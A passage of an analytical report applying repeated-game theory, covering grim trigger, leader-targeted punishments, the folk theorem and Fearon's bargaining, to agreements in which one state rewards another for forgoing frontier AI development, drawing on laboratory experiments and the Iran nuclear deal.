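A false alarm is a mistake about what the recipient did. The provider may also know that the recipient missed an obligation but not know why. For example, a government might promise to open a data centre to inspectors and then say that its legislature had blocked the visit. The provider may not be able to tell whether this is true or an excuse.

Yared (2010), in *A dynamic theory of war and peace*, models this problem with war as the punishment. An aggressive country demands concessions from a rival and can fight if it does not get them. In some periods the rival cannot concede, but only the rival knows when. A concession proves that the rival is cooperating, but when the rival does not concede, the aggressor cannot tell whether it was unable or unwilling. If the aggressor always excused missed concessions, the rival would claim to be unable every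 time.

In the most efficient arrangements, the aggressor first responds to failures by demanding more. After several failures in a row, the demands become so large that only the threat of war can make the rival meet them. War may follow, but it can be temporary, with the aggressor returning to peace because the rival may really have been unable to make the concessions. Yared also shows that no peace in the model is permanently safe, because concessions are worth making only if there is some risk of future war.

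Yared's example is the tribute that the Barbary States of North Africa demanded from the United States for the safe passage of its ships. The United States missed payments several times, partly because its budget was small and Congress resisted. The ruler of Tripoli raised his demands, and the First Barbary War followed in 1801. It ended in 1805 with some of the debt forgiven and the relationship restored. The United States then missed more payments, and its victory in a second war in 1815 ended the tribute system.

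In an AI deal, the provider could respond to a first missed inspection by requiring two inspections the next year, and suspend benefits only after repeated failures. Whether such suspensions could stay temporary would depend on conditions like those in Yared's model, where countries can keep returning to peace in the long run only if they are patient, war does them great harm and concessions require little sacrifice. Otherwise they end up in permanent war. Similarly, the recipient in an AI deal would need to care about the future, lose a lot without the benefits and give up little by complying. Since Yared's rival gets only peace in return for its concessions, the model is more useful for deciding the order of responses than the size of the benefits.

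### Punishments tied to a leader

All these strategies treat the recipient as a single actor. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, propose punishing only the leader who broke the agreement. Cooperation stops while that leader is in office and resumes with a successor.

The threat works through the country's own citizens. Suppose that replacing a leader costs them K once, while keeping the leader costs them the stake, s, every year. They replace the leader if K is at most δs/(1 − δ), which in the example is 18 at δ = 0.9 but only 2 at δ = 0.5. A leader who expects this compares the gain from a breakout with the loss of office. If holding office is worth ψ a year to the leader, compliance pays if

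δ ≥ g/(g + ψ).

With g = 4 and an invented ψ of 10, the threshold is about 0.29 when the threat targets the leader, compared with 0.67 when it targets the whole state. In McGillivray and Smith's example, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/11. Targeting the leader improves on grim trigger whenever the leader values a year in office more than the country values a year of the deal, as many leaders presumably do.

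It also avoids the problem of renegotiation, because citizens can end the punishment themselves by removing the leader. They may do so even if they wanted the breakout. If replacing a leader reduced their payoff by 1, the citizens in the example would gain 4 from the breakout, lose 1 by removing the leader, and then receive benefits again. The leader would be reluctant to break out, even if the decision were popular, because it would lead to losing office.

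These advantages depend on citizens in both countries being able to remove their leaders easily. If either leader is secure, the condition is the same as under ordinary grim trigger, and a breakdown can last as long as that leader stays in power. McGillivray and Smith give the example of Jordan, which lost the economic support of the Gulf states after refusing to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When King Hussein died in 1999, those states quickly offered help to his son's government, although Jordan's policies had hardly changed.

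A change of leader would be a poor test of compliance in an AI deal. The new leader would inherit the data centres, staff and any trained models, and could continue the project while receiving benefits again. The provider would therefore also need to verify that the project had stopped. It would also have to decide whom to hold responsible, which is harder if a cabinet or military agency approved the breakout. McGillivray and Smith leave that question to later research. A Hoover Institution essay that draws on their work adds that citizens have less reason to remove a leader if they do not know that doing so would end the punishment.

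### An experiment with mistakes

The theory shows which strategies could deter a breakout, but not which people would choose or how well those would do against each other. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied both questions in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, using 384 volunteers at a Harvard laboratory. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma that continued after each round with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8. Players knew when it had reversed their own move, but could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

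The treatments differed in how much a player's cooperation benefited the partner relative to its cost. At a ratio of 1.5, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated 32 per cent of the time. At ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4, cooperation could be an equilibrium, and players cooperated between 49 and 61 per cent of the time. FORRT, which tracks replications of published research, records a successful replication by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

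To identify the players' strategies, Fudenberg and colleagues compared each player's choices in the last four games with a list of candidates. They distinguished leniency (not punishing a first defection) from forgiveness (returning to cooperation after punishing). At the ratios of 2 and above, lenient strategies made up 60 to 63 per cent of play, and ordinary grim trigger made up 4 to 11 per cent. Many players said they had assumed a partner's first defection was an error.

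The table shows some of the results at the ratio of 4. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated the payoffs by simulating each strategy against the mix of strategies that players actually used.

| Strategy | Estimated share of players | Expected payoff in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tit for two tats (punish after two defections in a row) | 20% | 29.7 |
| Lenient grim trigger (defect forever after three rounds in a row with a defection) | 11% | 29.2 |
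| Tit for tat | 7% | 29.0 |
| Grim trigger | 4% | 24.0 |
| Always defect | 23% | 21.0 |

Grim trigger earned about a fifth less than tit for two tats. The lenient version of grim trigger did almost as well as the best strategy, even though its punishment is permanent. At the ratio of 2, the two highest-earning strategies that people played were lenient but unforgiving. Waiting before punishing therefore seems to have mattered more than forgiving afterwards. But the games lasted only about eight rounds on average, so players had little time to benefit from renewed cooperation.

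Errors also had less effect when they were rare. At the ratio of 4, players cooperated 78 per cent of the time with no errors, 82 per cent with an error rate of 1/16 and 59 per cent with a rate of 1/8.

These results are good evidence that people can sustain cooperation despite mistakes, and that retaliating after a single defection lowers payoffs when mistakes are common. They are much weaker evidence of how governments would behave. The volunteers were anonymous, took an average of 1.3 seconds over each decision and earned about $22. They could not talk to their partners, ask for an inspection or explain an apparent violation. Governments can do all three, which should make it easier to forgive an honest mistake. But governments also face domestic pressure, and a breakout could harm the provider far more than a defection harmed a player in the experiment.

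Governments would also have more time to look for loopholes than the participants did. Tit for two tats was not an equilibrium in any of the treatments, because a player could defect every other round without intentionally triggering a punishment. At the ratios of 2.5 and 4, defecting in the first round and then playing tit for two tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used. Nobody seems to have found this strategy in a 90-minute session, but a state with a staff of analysts probably would. A provider that wanted to be lenient would do better to check a first alarm thoroughly than to excuse a confirmed breakout.

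## Why the provider must also gain from continuing

The threats described so far deter the recipient only if the provider keeps providing the benefits while the recipient complies. But the provider is also tempted to stop. In the invented example, its payoff in a year when the recipient holds back is 8 if it withholds the benefits and 3 if it provides them. The prospect that the recipient will resume development discourages the provider from withholding.

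### What the provider is willing to pay

Let x be what a year of benefits costs the provider. If it keeps paying, it gets h − x every year, which is worth (h − x)/(1 − δ) today. If it stops, it gets h this year, because the recipient reacts only next year, and 0 from then on. Paying is at least as good as stopping if

(h − x)/(1 − δ) ≥ h.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives h − x ≥ h − δh, so the provider's condition is

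x ≤ δh.

The provider will always pay less than the full value of restraint, because this year's payment protects restraint only from next year on. If restraint is worth h = 8 a year to the provider, it will pay up to 7.2 a year at δ = 0.9 and up to 4 at δ = 0.5.

The condition assumes that the recipient can restart its project within a year. If restarting a frontier project would take L years, the provider could stop paying and still benefit from the recipient's restraint during that time, so the most it would pay falls to δ^L × h. At δ = 0.9, that is about 5.8 for three years and 4.7 for five, so a provider paying 5 would do better to stop if restarting took five years. A recipient that dissolves its research teams and sells its data centres is therefore less likely to cheat, but it also gives the provider more reason to stop paying.

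### The range of workable payments

If the benefit is money, it costs the provider what it is worth to the recipient, so x = b. The payment must then be large enough to keep the recipient from breaking out and small enough for the provider to keep paying:

a + g(1 − δ)/δ ≤ b ≤ δh.

| δ | Least that deters breakout | Most the provider will pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
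| 0.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 7.2 |

No payment works in the first two rows. In the example, the lower and upper limits on the payment are equal when 8δ² + δ − 4 = 0, which gives a δ of about 0.65. As patience increases and δ rises above that value, the lower limit falls towards 3 and the upper limit rises towards 8. The range is also wider when a benefit costs the provider less than it is worth to the recipient, because the upper limit then applies only to the provider's cost.

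The two states need not be equally patient. The lower limit on the yearly benefit depends on the recipient's discount factor, and the upper limit depends on the provider's. A recipient with a δ of 0.5 needs a benefit of 7 a year, which only a provider with a δ of at least 0.875 would provide.

The value of restraint can also change with the government. Suppose one administration values restraint at 8 a year and its successor at 4. At δ = 0.9, the successor would pay at most 3.6, so it would stop a payment of 5. Both administrations would make a payment between 3.4 and 3.6, but the recipient would be only just willing to comply.

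The recipient may not know how much the provider values its restraint. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac, 2012) studies this problem in a setting where one party pays another for work and only the payer knows how well it would do if they parted. If the payer sets the terms, it wants to understate how well it would do alone. The other party then believes its promises of large payments and does more work, and the payer can break those promises later. If the other party sets the terms, the payer wants to exaggerate how well it would do alone, to get a better price. A provider's statements about how much it needs the deal are therefore weak evidence, whichever side sets the terms.

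### The surplus that both sides share

In *Relational Incentive Contracts*, Levin (2003) analyses agreements between a payer and a worker that no court enforces. In general, such an agreement holds only if the future relationship is worth at least as much to the two parties together as their combined gains from cheating. In the AI deal, the joint surplus is h − a per year, or 5 in the example, and the payment only determines how the two parties divide it.

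The recipient's temptation is g, and the provider's is the payment it could keep, b. Adding the two conditions gives

δ(h − a)/(1 − δ) ≥ g + b.

At δ = 0.9 and b = 5, the left side is 45 and the right side is 9. This summed condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a badly chosen payment could still leave one side better off cheating.

Paying at the end of the year, after inspectors have reported, reduces the total temptation. A recipient that breaks out then loses that year's payment too, so its temptation is only g − b. The provider's temptation is still b, and the sum becomes

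δ(h − a)/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

The payment no longer appears in this condition, and whenever the condition holds, some payment will keep both sides to the agreement. The lowest workable δ falls from about 0.65 to 0.44, assuming the recipient would still gain 4 by breaking out. At δ = 0.5, any payment from 3.5 to 4 would work. As with a bond, though, the provider could keep the money by alleging a violation.

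A neutral bank could reduce that risk by holding the year's payment until inspectors independent of both governments confirmed compliance. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, notes that almost all contracts combine self-enforcement with outside enforcement. If both sides could fully trust the bank and the inspectors, a payment between 4 and 8 would work even in a one-year deal. However, it would be difficult to find a bank that a major power cannot pressure.

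### A race between a leader and a laggard

So far, a and h have been fixed. In *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 draft, they would change as one state pulled ahead of the other. Stafford and Trager model two states that accumulate AI knowledge, with the leader starting some number of discoveries ahead of the laggard. Each period has three steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both states.
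2. Both states see the results. Each new discovery at the frontier has some chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race. Neither state knows in advance which discovery it will be.
3. The state that is ahead decides how much knowledge to give the other. The recipient of that knowledge runs no risk of accidents with it, because the leader has already tested it.

The states split the income from knowledge they both have, while the leader keeps all the income from knowledge only it has. In every period after the first state reaches transformative AI, that state receives a reward and the other bears a cost.

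Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader shares nothing after the final discovery, which brings transformative AI. Both sides use grim trigger, so they return permanently to racing if the leader ever fails to share after an earlier discovery or the laggard ever does research. Depending on the race, both states continue until one wins, or a state that falls far enough behind gives up.

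The leader gains the certainty of winning. The laggard gains knowledge without paying for research, and both avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused. But the laggard accepts that it will lose and must live with the consequences forever. A state would agree to this only if it thought its chances in a race were poor.

Sharing knowledge is like paying money in that the leader loses as much as the laggard gains, because half the income from the knowledge passes to the laggard. Any advantage it has over money comes from keeping the laggard close enough to threaten a race.

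### Why the gap can be too small or too large

A wider gap makes racing less attractive to the laggard, which lowers a. It also makes the laggard less dangerous to the leader, which lowers h. A deal needs a to be low and h to be high, so a wider gap makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

Stafford and Trager illustrate this with a numerical example. The discount factor is 0.95, and research produces a discovery 40 per cent of the time. Each discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI and brings in 0.9 a period. Winning the race is worth 1 a period. The table shows who would break the deal at different gaps, depending on how bad it is to lose the race.

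| Gap in discoveries | Losing costs 4 a period | Losing costs 1 a period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Laggard | Leader |
| 2 | Neither | Leader |
| 3 or more | Leader | Leader |

Rough arithmetic with these numbers shows why the leader breaks the deal when the gap is wide. If it withholds one discovery, it keeps an extra 0.45 a period permanently, worth about 9 in present value. If it keeps the deal, it avoids accidents from the laggard's research that would lower its payoff by an expected 0.25 a period until the race ended. Avoiding them is worth a little under 3. Most of the remaining reason to share has to come from the risk of losing the race, which is considerable when the laggard is two discoveries behind but shrinks as the gap widens.

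When losing lowers a state's payoff by 4 a period, winning instead of losing is worth 5 a period to the laggard. If it is one discovery behind, its chance of winning is good enough that it would rather race than accept the deal. When losing lowers the payoff by only 1, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would break it at any gap because it has too little to fear from losing.

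Stafford and Trager call the need for a moderate gap the Goldilocks effect. It appears when discoveries come often enough, the income from each is in a middle range, any one discovery is unlikely to be transformative, and the stakes of winning or losing are high. As the stakes rise, the leader becomes willing to share at wider gaps, until some of those gaps are also wide enough for the laggard.

The effect depends on how much ordinary discoveries earn and how harmful accidents are. If ordinary discoveries earn little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race with or without a deal. If they earn a great deal, no deal is possible, whatever the gap. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will keep sharing however far ahead it is, just to prevent the laggard's research.

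The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the middling case, in their account. The countries that won concessions during the negotiations included several that US intelligence had estimated in 1958 could develop nuclear weapons within a decade. Most other countries were far enough from a weapon that help with nuclear energy was a good inducement to join.

This is a plausible reading of the history, but applying the model to AI would require measuring the gap, which Stafford and Trager leave aside. The failures in the table also apply only to a deal in which the leader shares one discovery for each one it makes. At a gap of 1, a larger inducement might keep the laggard from racing, if the leader were willing to provide it.

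### Technology compared with cash

In an extension of the model, the leader provides cash, and its willingness to pay shrinks as the gap grows. The condition x ≤ δh shows how such a deal can fail from the start. Suppose the value of restraint to the provider starts at 8 and falls by 1 a year, while the cost of restraint stays at 3. In the sixth year, restraint is worth only 3, and no payment would leave both sides better off. Both sides then know the fifth year is the last, so the deal fails in that year and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier year, even though restraint was worth more than it cost in all five.

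In Stafford and Trager's model, discoveries come at random, so the last year is uncertain, but the laggard can predict it fairly well when discoveries come quickly. Sharing technology can still work in those conditions, as long as transformative AI is far off. In some cases, a cash deal holds for a while, but the leader eventually stops paying and a race begins that a technology deal could have prevented.

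In other cases, only cash works. This may be because the leader can adjust a payment to suit the laggard, whereas sharing one discovery for each new discovery is a fixed rate. Cash is also safer if something unexpected makes the laggard want to race again, because the laggard will be further behind by then and less of a threat. Anyone who values safety over fairness to the laggard might prefer cash for that reason.

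AI access is like cash in this comparison. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could let the laggard use its technology through an online interface without revealing how it works. This would not improve the laggard's own ability to build AI. The provider would be safer from a breakout, but the recipient would become less and less able to threaten a provider that cut off access.

### Secret research and hidden discoveries

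The basic model assumes that each side can see what the other is doing, but in a second extension the laggard can do research in secret. With luck, it may reach transformative AI first, and otherwise the leader keeps sharing knowledge with it. However, the laggard cannot make much use of what it discovers without giving itself away, and an accident would reveal the project and end the deal.

For some parameter values, the laggard would cheat, so the leader would not agree to share. The deal can hold even though the leader cannot inspect the laggard, for instance when transformative AI is likely to take a long time or when accidents are frequent or very harmful. Even if secret research never caused accidents, some laggards would comply to save the cost of research, since they would get the leader's discoveries anyway.

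That result is encouraging for a provider with poor intelligence, but it depends on how far off transformative AI is. Secret research is a bad bet partly because the wait is long. If a recipient came to think the decisive discovery was close, the same agreement would need much better inspection.

The leader can also cheat in secret, by hiding discoveries that it should share. In a third extension, the laggard cannot see when the leader makes a discovery, so the two agree that the leader will hand over one unit of knowledge at regular intervals. If a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to give, the laggard cannot distinguish this from cheating, and the deal ends. Such a schedule can still be an equilibrium if discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their benefits are moderate, and each is unlikely to be transformative. Stafford and Trager add that a leader would probably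 have to forgo selling products based on its discoveries to keep them hidden, which would be expensive.

A payment in money is much easier to verify. Either it arrives or it does not.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In the Iran nuclear deal, the provider stopped cooperating first. The 2015 agreement lifted sanctions in exchange for restrictions on Iran's nuclear activities (Reuters, *Factbox-Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump*, 2026). On 8 May 2018, the United States withdrew and began to reimpose the sanctions. It did so despite evidence that Iran was still complying, as Nicholas Miller notes in his commentary *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Center for a New American Security, 2019).

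The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Ending United States Participation* (2018) gave reasons that correspond to both sides of the provider's condition. It said that the deal had at best delayed Iran's ability to pursue nuclear weapons, which implies a low h, and that it had enriched the Iranian government and enabled its "malign behavior", which implies a high x. The previous administration had judged the same deal worth making. Official justifications don't reliably show what a government values, but a deal can fail this way after an election even if the recipient's behavior doesn't change.

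Iran kept to the main limits for about another year before it began to exceed them. As in the derivation above, the United States benefited from Iran's restraint for a time without providing the sanctions relief, then lost that benefit.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and a wider war followed in 2026. In June 2026, the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end it. According to the text Axios published in *READ* (2026), the memorandum opened 60 days of nuclear talks, during which the United States would waive sanctions on Iranian oil. It also provided for much larger economic incentives if Iran signed a final nuclear deal.

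The waiver lasted less than a month. The United States revoked it in July after Iran attacked three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, as CBS News reported in *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers* (2026). Iran called the revocation a "clear violation" of the memorandum, according to IANS's *Iran accuses US of violating June MoU after sanctions relief reversal* (2026). Since the memorandum also called on Iran to open the strait, each side could say the other broke it first. Grim trigger helps little in such a dispute because both sides can claim to be carrying out the punishment.

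The provider's ability to deliver was also in doubt. Arab News, in *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026), reported that the promised relief depended partly on a deeply divided UN Security Council. A recipient that receives nothing may not know whether the provider is unwilling to deliver or, like the rival in Yared's model, unable to.

By November 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency still had no access to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran had not accounted for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned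 about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

The 2018 withdrawal does not explain all of this. The later attacks had other causes too, and nobody knows how long the original deal would have lasted without the withdrawal. The case is better evidence that a provider can abandon a complying recipient than it is of what must happen afterward.

Other recipients may have learned from it. Miller argues that the United States had already weakened its promises elsewhere. Sanctions on Iraq continued after it dismantled its weapons programmes. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003, and in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. North Korea cheated on its 1994 agreement by starting a secret enrichment programme, but only after the United States had repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised.

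*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) explains why such a record matters. A threat works only if the target believes that complying will avert the punishment. A state that expects to suffer either way has no reason to concede, even if the threat is severe and credible. Steps that make a threat more believable can also make the promise to spare a compliant state less believable, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. A provider that gained the power to cut off a recipient's computing overnight would have a better threat against breakout, but the recipient might worry more that the provider would use that power even if it complied.

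One of Pauly's remedies is to separate demands, so that a state that gives way on one issue escapes some of the punishment even while other disputes continue. Miller similarly suggests putting non-proliferation ahead of other disagreements. In an AI deal, the provider could promise not to suspend benefits over trade or human rights. The provider would give up a source of leverage by making this promise, and a later government might not keep it. Miller therefore also recommends involving Congress early and giving it a chance to vote a deal down, since legislators who have accepted a deal are less likely to undermine it with new sanctions.

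## What the folk theorem establishes and what it leaves open

Grim trigger, suspensions and tit for tat are only a few of the strategies open to the two states. The folk theorem is a more general result about which outcomes patient players could sustain with any strategies. It got its name because game theorists knew the first version in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

### The range of outcomes

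The theorem concerns average payoffs. A state's average payoff is the present value of its payoffs multiplied by 1 − δ, so a recipient that gets 5 every year has an average of 5 whatever its discount factor.

A combination of average payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it by repeating one cell of the payoff table or by rotating among several. In the invented example, keeping the deal every year gives the recipient 5 and the provider 3. Another feasible combination arises if the recipient always refrains but the provider supplies benefits in only three years out of four. If both states are very patient, the recipient then averages about 3.75 and the provider about 4.25.

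A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it makes its best reply. The provider hurts the recipient most by withholding benefits. The recipient's best reply is then to develop, so its reservation value is 3. The recipient hurts the provider most by developing, and the provider's best reply is then to withhold, which makes its reservation value 0.

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) shows that, for each feasible combination of payoffs that gives every player strictly more than some equilibrium of the one-shot game, the players can sustain it in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if their discount factor δ is close enough to 1. The proof uses grim trigger. As δ approaches 1, the present value of losing even a small amount every year grows without limit, so for a patient enough player the loss outweighs any one-shot gain.

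In the AI deal, the one-shot equilibrium gives the recipient 3 and the provider 0, and restraint creates 8 a year to divide. By Friedman's theorem, sufficiently patient states can therefore sustain any yearly payment strictly between 3 and 8, the range in which both are better off than with no deal. These are the same limits that the range of workable payments approached as δ rose. Payments near either limit require one of the states to be very patient. A payment of 3.1 requires the recipient's δ to be at least 0.976, and a payment of 7.9 requires the provider's δ to be at least 0.988.

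### Threats harsher than ending the deal

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended the result from outcomes better than the one-shot equilibrium to outcomes better than the reservation values. It showed that two players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each more than its reservation value, without further conditions.

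Earlier proofs by Aumann and Shapley and by Rubinstein covered players who do not discount the future. The punishments in those proofs can fail once players discount. If punishing hurts the punisher more than the offender, the punisher will do it only under threat of a longer punishment, which somebody else must then have a reason to carry out, and so on. Lengthening the threats does not solve the problem, because players give little weight to distant years. In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution, both players hold each other to their reservation values for a set number of years and then return to the agreement. If either departs from the punishment, the count starts again, so departing only delays the return to the agreement.

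In the basic AI example this extension adds nothing, because the reservation values are the same 3 and 0 as in the one-shot equilibrium. It matters if the provider can hurt the recipient more than by withholding benefits. Suppose the trade embargo from the earlier example, which lowers the provider's payoff by 10 a year, lowers the recipient's by 2 a year (another invented number). The recipient's reservation value then falls to 3 − 2 = 1, which is what it gets by developing under the embargo.

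A permanent embargo was a bluff, but the threat of a five-year embargo followed by a return to the deal can be credible. Suppose δ = 0.95 and the deal pays the recipient only 2 a year. Breaking out would gain the recipient 4, but it would then lose 1 a year for five years. Those losses are worth about 4.3 today, more than the gain, so it complies. If it did break out, the provider would face five years at −10 and then receive 6 a year for good, worth about 48 in total. Skipping a year of the embargo would leave the provider with the same 48 a year later, worth about 45 today, so it would rather carry out the embargo without delay.

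The threat is therefore credible, and the recipient forgoes frontier AI for less than the 3 a year it would earn with no deal. It is unlikely to have signed such a deal freely, so the theorem in its general form covers coercion as well as exchange. Farrell and Maskin's objection applies strongly here, since both governments would rather skip the embargo and resume the deal at once.

For three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem requires an additional condition, full dimensionality, which roughly means that the players' payoffs can vary independently. In their example of a game without it, three players always receive identical payoffs. Two of them can hold the third to 0 in a single round, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, because rewarding the punishers also rewards the offender. A coalition of provider states would usually meet the condition,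 since its members could compensate one another for losses from withholding benefits.

### Possible is not the same as likely

The folk theorem identifies deals that could last, but it does not predict that states will make one, because greater patience adds equilibria without removing the one in which there is no deal. In a prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an illustration, constant defection is the only equilibrium when the discount factor δ is below 1/2. At δ = 1/2, there are many others, including permanent cooperation, but constant defection is still an equilibrium.

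The theorem also does not determine how the states split the gains. Patient states can sustain an annual payment of either 4 or 7 in equilibrium, and the difference is worth 3 a year to each side.

The theorem also assumes that the players face the same payoffs every round and don't know which round will be the last. Fudenberg and Maskin relax the second assumption by letting each player suspect that the other might be "crazy". One kind of crazy player keeps an agreement for as long as everyone else has kept it, even in the last round. A self-interested player then has reason to keep it too, at least while many rounds remain, because breaking it would end cooperation that might otherwise continue.

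Fudenberg and Maskin's proof gives a number of remaining years that is sure to be enough for compliance. In the AI example, ignoring discounting, if each state gives the other a one-in-ten chance of being so faithful, both will comply as long as 44 years remain. At even odds, eight years are enough. These bounds are crude, and compliance might continue with fewer years left, but a little doubt does not obviously sustain a ten-year treaty. It also leaves open which outcome the states will reach, because Fudenberg and Maskin show that varying the kind of craziness players suspect can produce any outcome in the original range.

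The assumption of unchanging payoffs is harder to defend for AI, because a successful breakout could change the game for good.

### Holding out for better terms

When several deals would last and the two sides rank them differently, they have to bargain over which one to adopt. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) argues that nearly all international cooperation involves bargaining first and enforcement afterwards, and that patience makes a deal easier to enforce but can make it harder to reach.

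Fearon's model has two phases:

1. Two states choose between two possible deals. State 1 prefers one and state 2 the other, but each would rather have either than none. They hold out, paying the costs of having no agreement, until one gives in.
2. They carry out the chosen deal as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with grim trigger as the punishment.

Patience makes a deal easier to enforce in the enforcement phase, as the basic condition suggests. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat.

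In the bargaining phase, patience makes holding out more attractive, because a patient state places more value on the future benefits of better terms and loses relatively little by waiting a year. In the equilibria with delay, neither side knows when the other will concede, but each knows the odds, which leave it indifferent between conceding now and waiting.

The AI example shows how long this could take. Suppose the only two candidates are payments of 4 and 6, and let r again be the yearly discount rate. The recipient loses 1 a year by waiting, since it could accept 4 instead of earning 3. If the provider gives in, the recipient gains 2 a year forever, worth 2/r. The recipient is therefore indifferent between waiting and accepting 4 if the provider gives in at a rate of r/2 a year. The provider loses 2 a year by waiting, since it could pay 6 for restraint worth 8, and it also gains 2/r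 if the other side gives in. For the provider to be indifferent, the recipient must give in at a rate of r a year. The two rates sum to 1.5r, so the expected wait is 1/(1.5r) years.

At a discount rate of 20 per cent, that is about 3.3 years; at 10 per cent it is 6.7 years, and at 5 per cent 13.3 years. In these equilibria the states also waste what they are fighting over. Each is indifferent to conceding at once, so its expected payoff is no higher than if it had accepted the worse deal on the first day.

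Other equilibria are faster, and in some of them one side concedes immediately. In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and states discount at 10 per cent a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium of that example, the states agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. The wait is longer in the AI example because the gap between the two payments is larger relative to what the states lose without a deal.

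Trade negotiations fit this account fairly well. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down over farm subsidies. Fearon thinks they bargained hard because they expected the result to bind them. He acknowledges that complex subject matter and domestic politics also slow trade talks, so the cases do not isolate the effect of patience.

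States that expect a deal to collapse have no reason to fight over its terms, so hard bargaining over an AI deal would be a mildly encouraging sign that they expect it to be enforced. Quick agreement on vague terms might mean that neither side expects to be bound.

### How much costly delay helps

In Fearon's model, greater losses from delay shorten a standoff but do not rule out a long one. The wait for a deal is a multiple of 1/r, and greater losses reduce only the multiple, so the wait still grows without limit as states become more patient.

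The effect is different if the opportunity for a deal might disappear, for example because the recipient's own project advances so far that no payment could persuade the recipient to stop. If Fearon's model includes a 10 per cent annual risk of this, which an agreement would end, each state risks losing the deal by waiting. The combined rate at which the states concede then rises from 1.5r to 1.5(r + 0.1), where r is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the expected wait for a concession falls from 13.3 years to 4.4, and it never exceeds 6.7 years, however patient the states are. But at that 5 per cent rate, the opportunity would still disappear before either state conceded almost a third of the time.

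A second reply is that states can compromise, for instance on a payment of 5. Fearon accepts that parties typically agree at once in models where they can make any offer and know each other's payoffs. But delay can return if each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because a state proves that it can manage without one by holding out. In Fearon's version with private costs, the expected delay is about 1/r, or ten years at a rate of 10 per cent. A provider might avoid some of this delay by proposing a simple formula early, such as matching what the recipient spends on its frontier programme, before either government has staked its reputation on a number.

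### Cooperation above the threshold in the laboratory

Since theory leaves the outcome open, economists have studied how people play repeated games. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the computer continued the game with a fixed probability of 1/2 or 3/4, which served as the discount factor δ. Each student played between 23 and 77 games with changing partners, so they could learn from experience.

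A player who defected alone earned 50 points, and the partner earned 12. Mutual defection gave each player 25 points, and mutual cooperation gave each 32, 40 or 48, depending on the treatment.

The table gives two discount-factor thresholds for each payoff. The first comes from the basic condition. The second is the lowest δ at which a player does better with grim trigger than by always defecting, when the partner is equally likely to do either. Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant when grim trigger is the better choice at these odds.

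| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Cooperation is an equilibrium from | Cooperation is risk-dominant from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | δ = 0.72 | δ = 0.82 |
| 40 | δ = 0.40 | δ = 0.61 |
| 48 | δ = 0.08 | δ = 0.39 |

With a payoff of 32 and δ = 1/2, cooperation was not an equilibrium, and it fell to low levels as the students gained experience. In the other five treatments it was an equilibrium, but experience did not reliably increase it. Where cooperation was also risk-dominant, it rose on average but fell in several sessions. It reached high levels only when both the payoff and the chance of another round were high enough. Renegotiation probably does not explain why cooperation failed in some of these five treatments, because in all of them mutual cooperation would survive most versions of Farrell and Maskin's test.

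The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. The table shows the share of players that the survey's statistical model predicts will cooperate in the first round of a game when the one-shot gain is half the stake.

| Experience | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
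| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Experienced players respond strongly to the chance of future rounds, but beginners barely respond. With these payoffs, the discount-factor threshold for cooperation is 1/3, yet at δ = 0.5 half of the experienced players still defect in the first round.

### The risk of being the only one to cooperate

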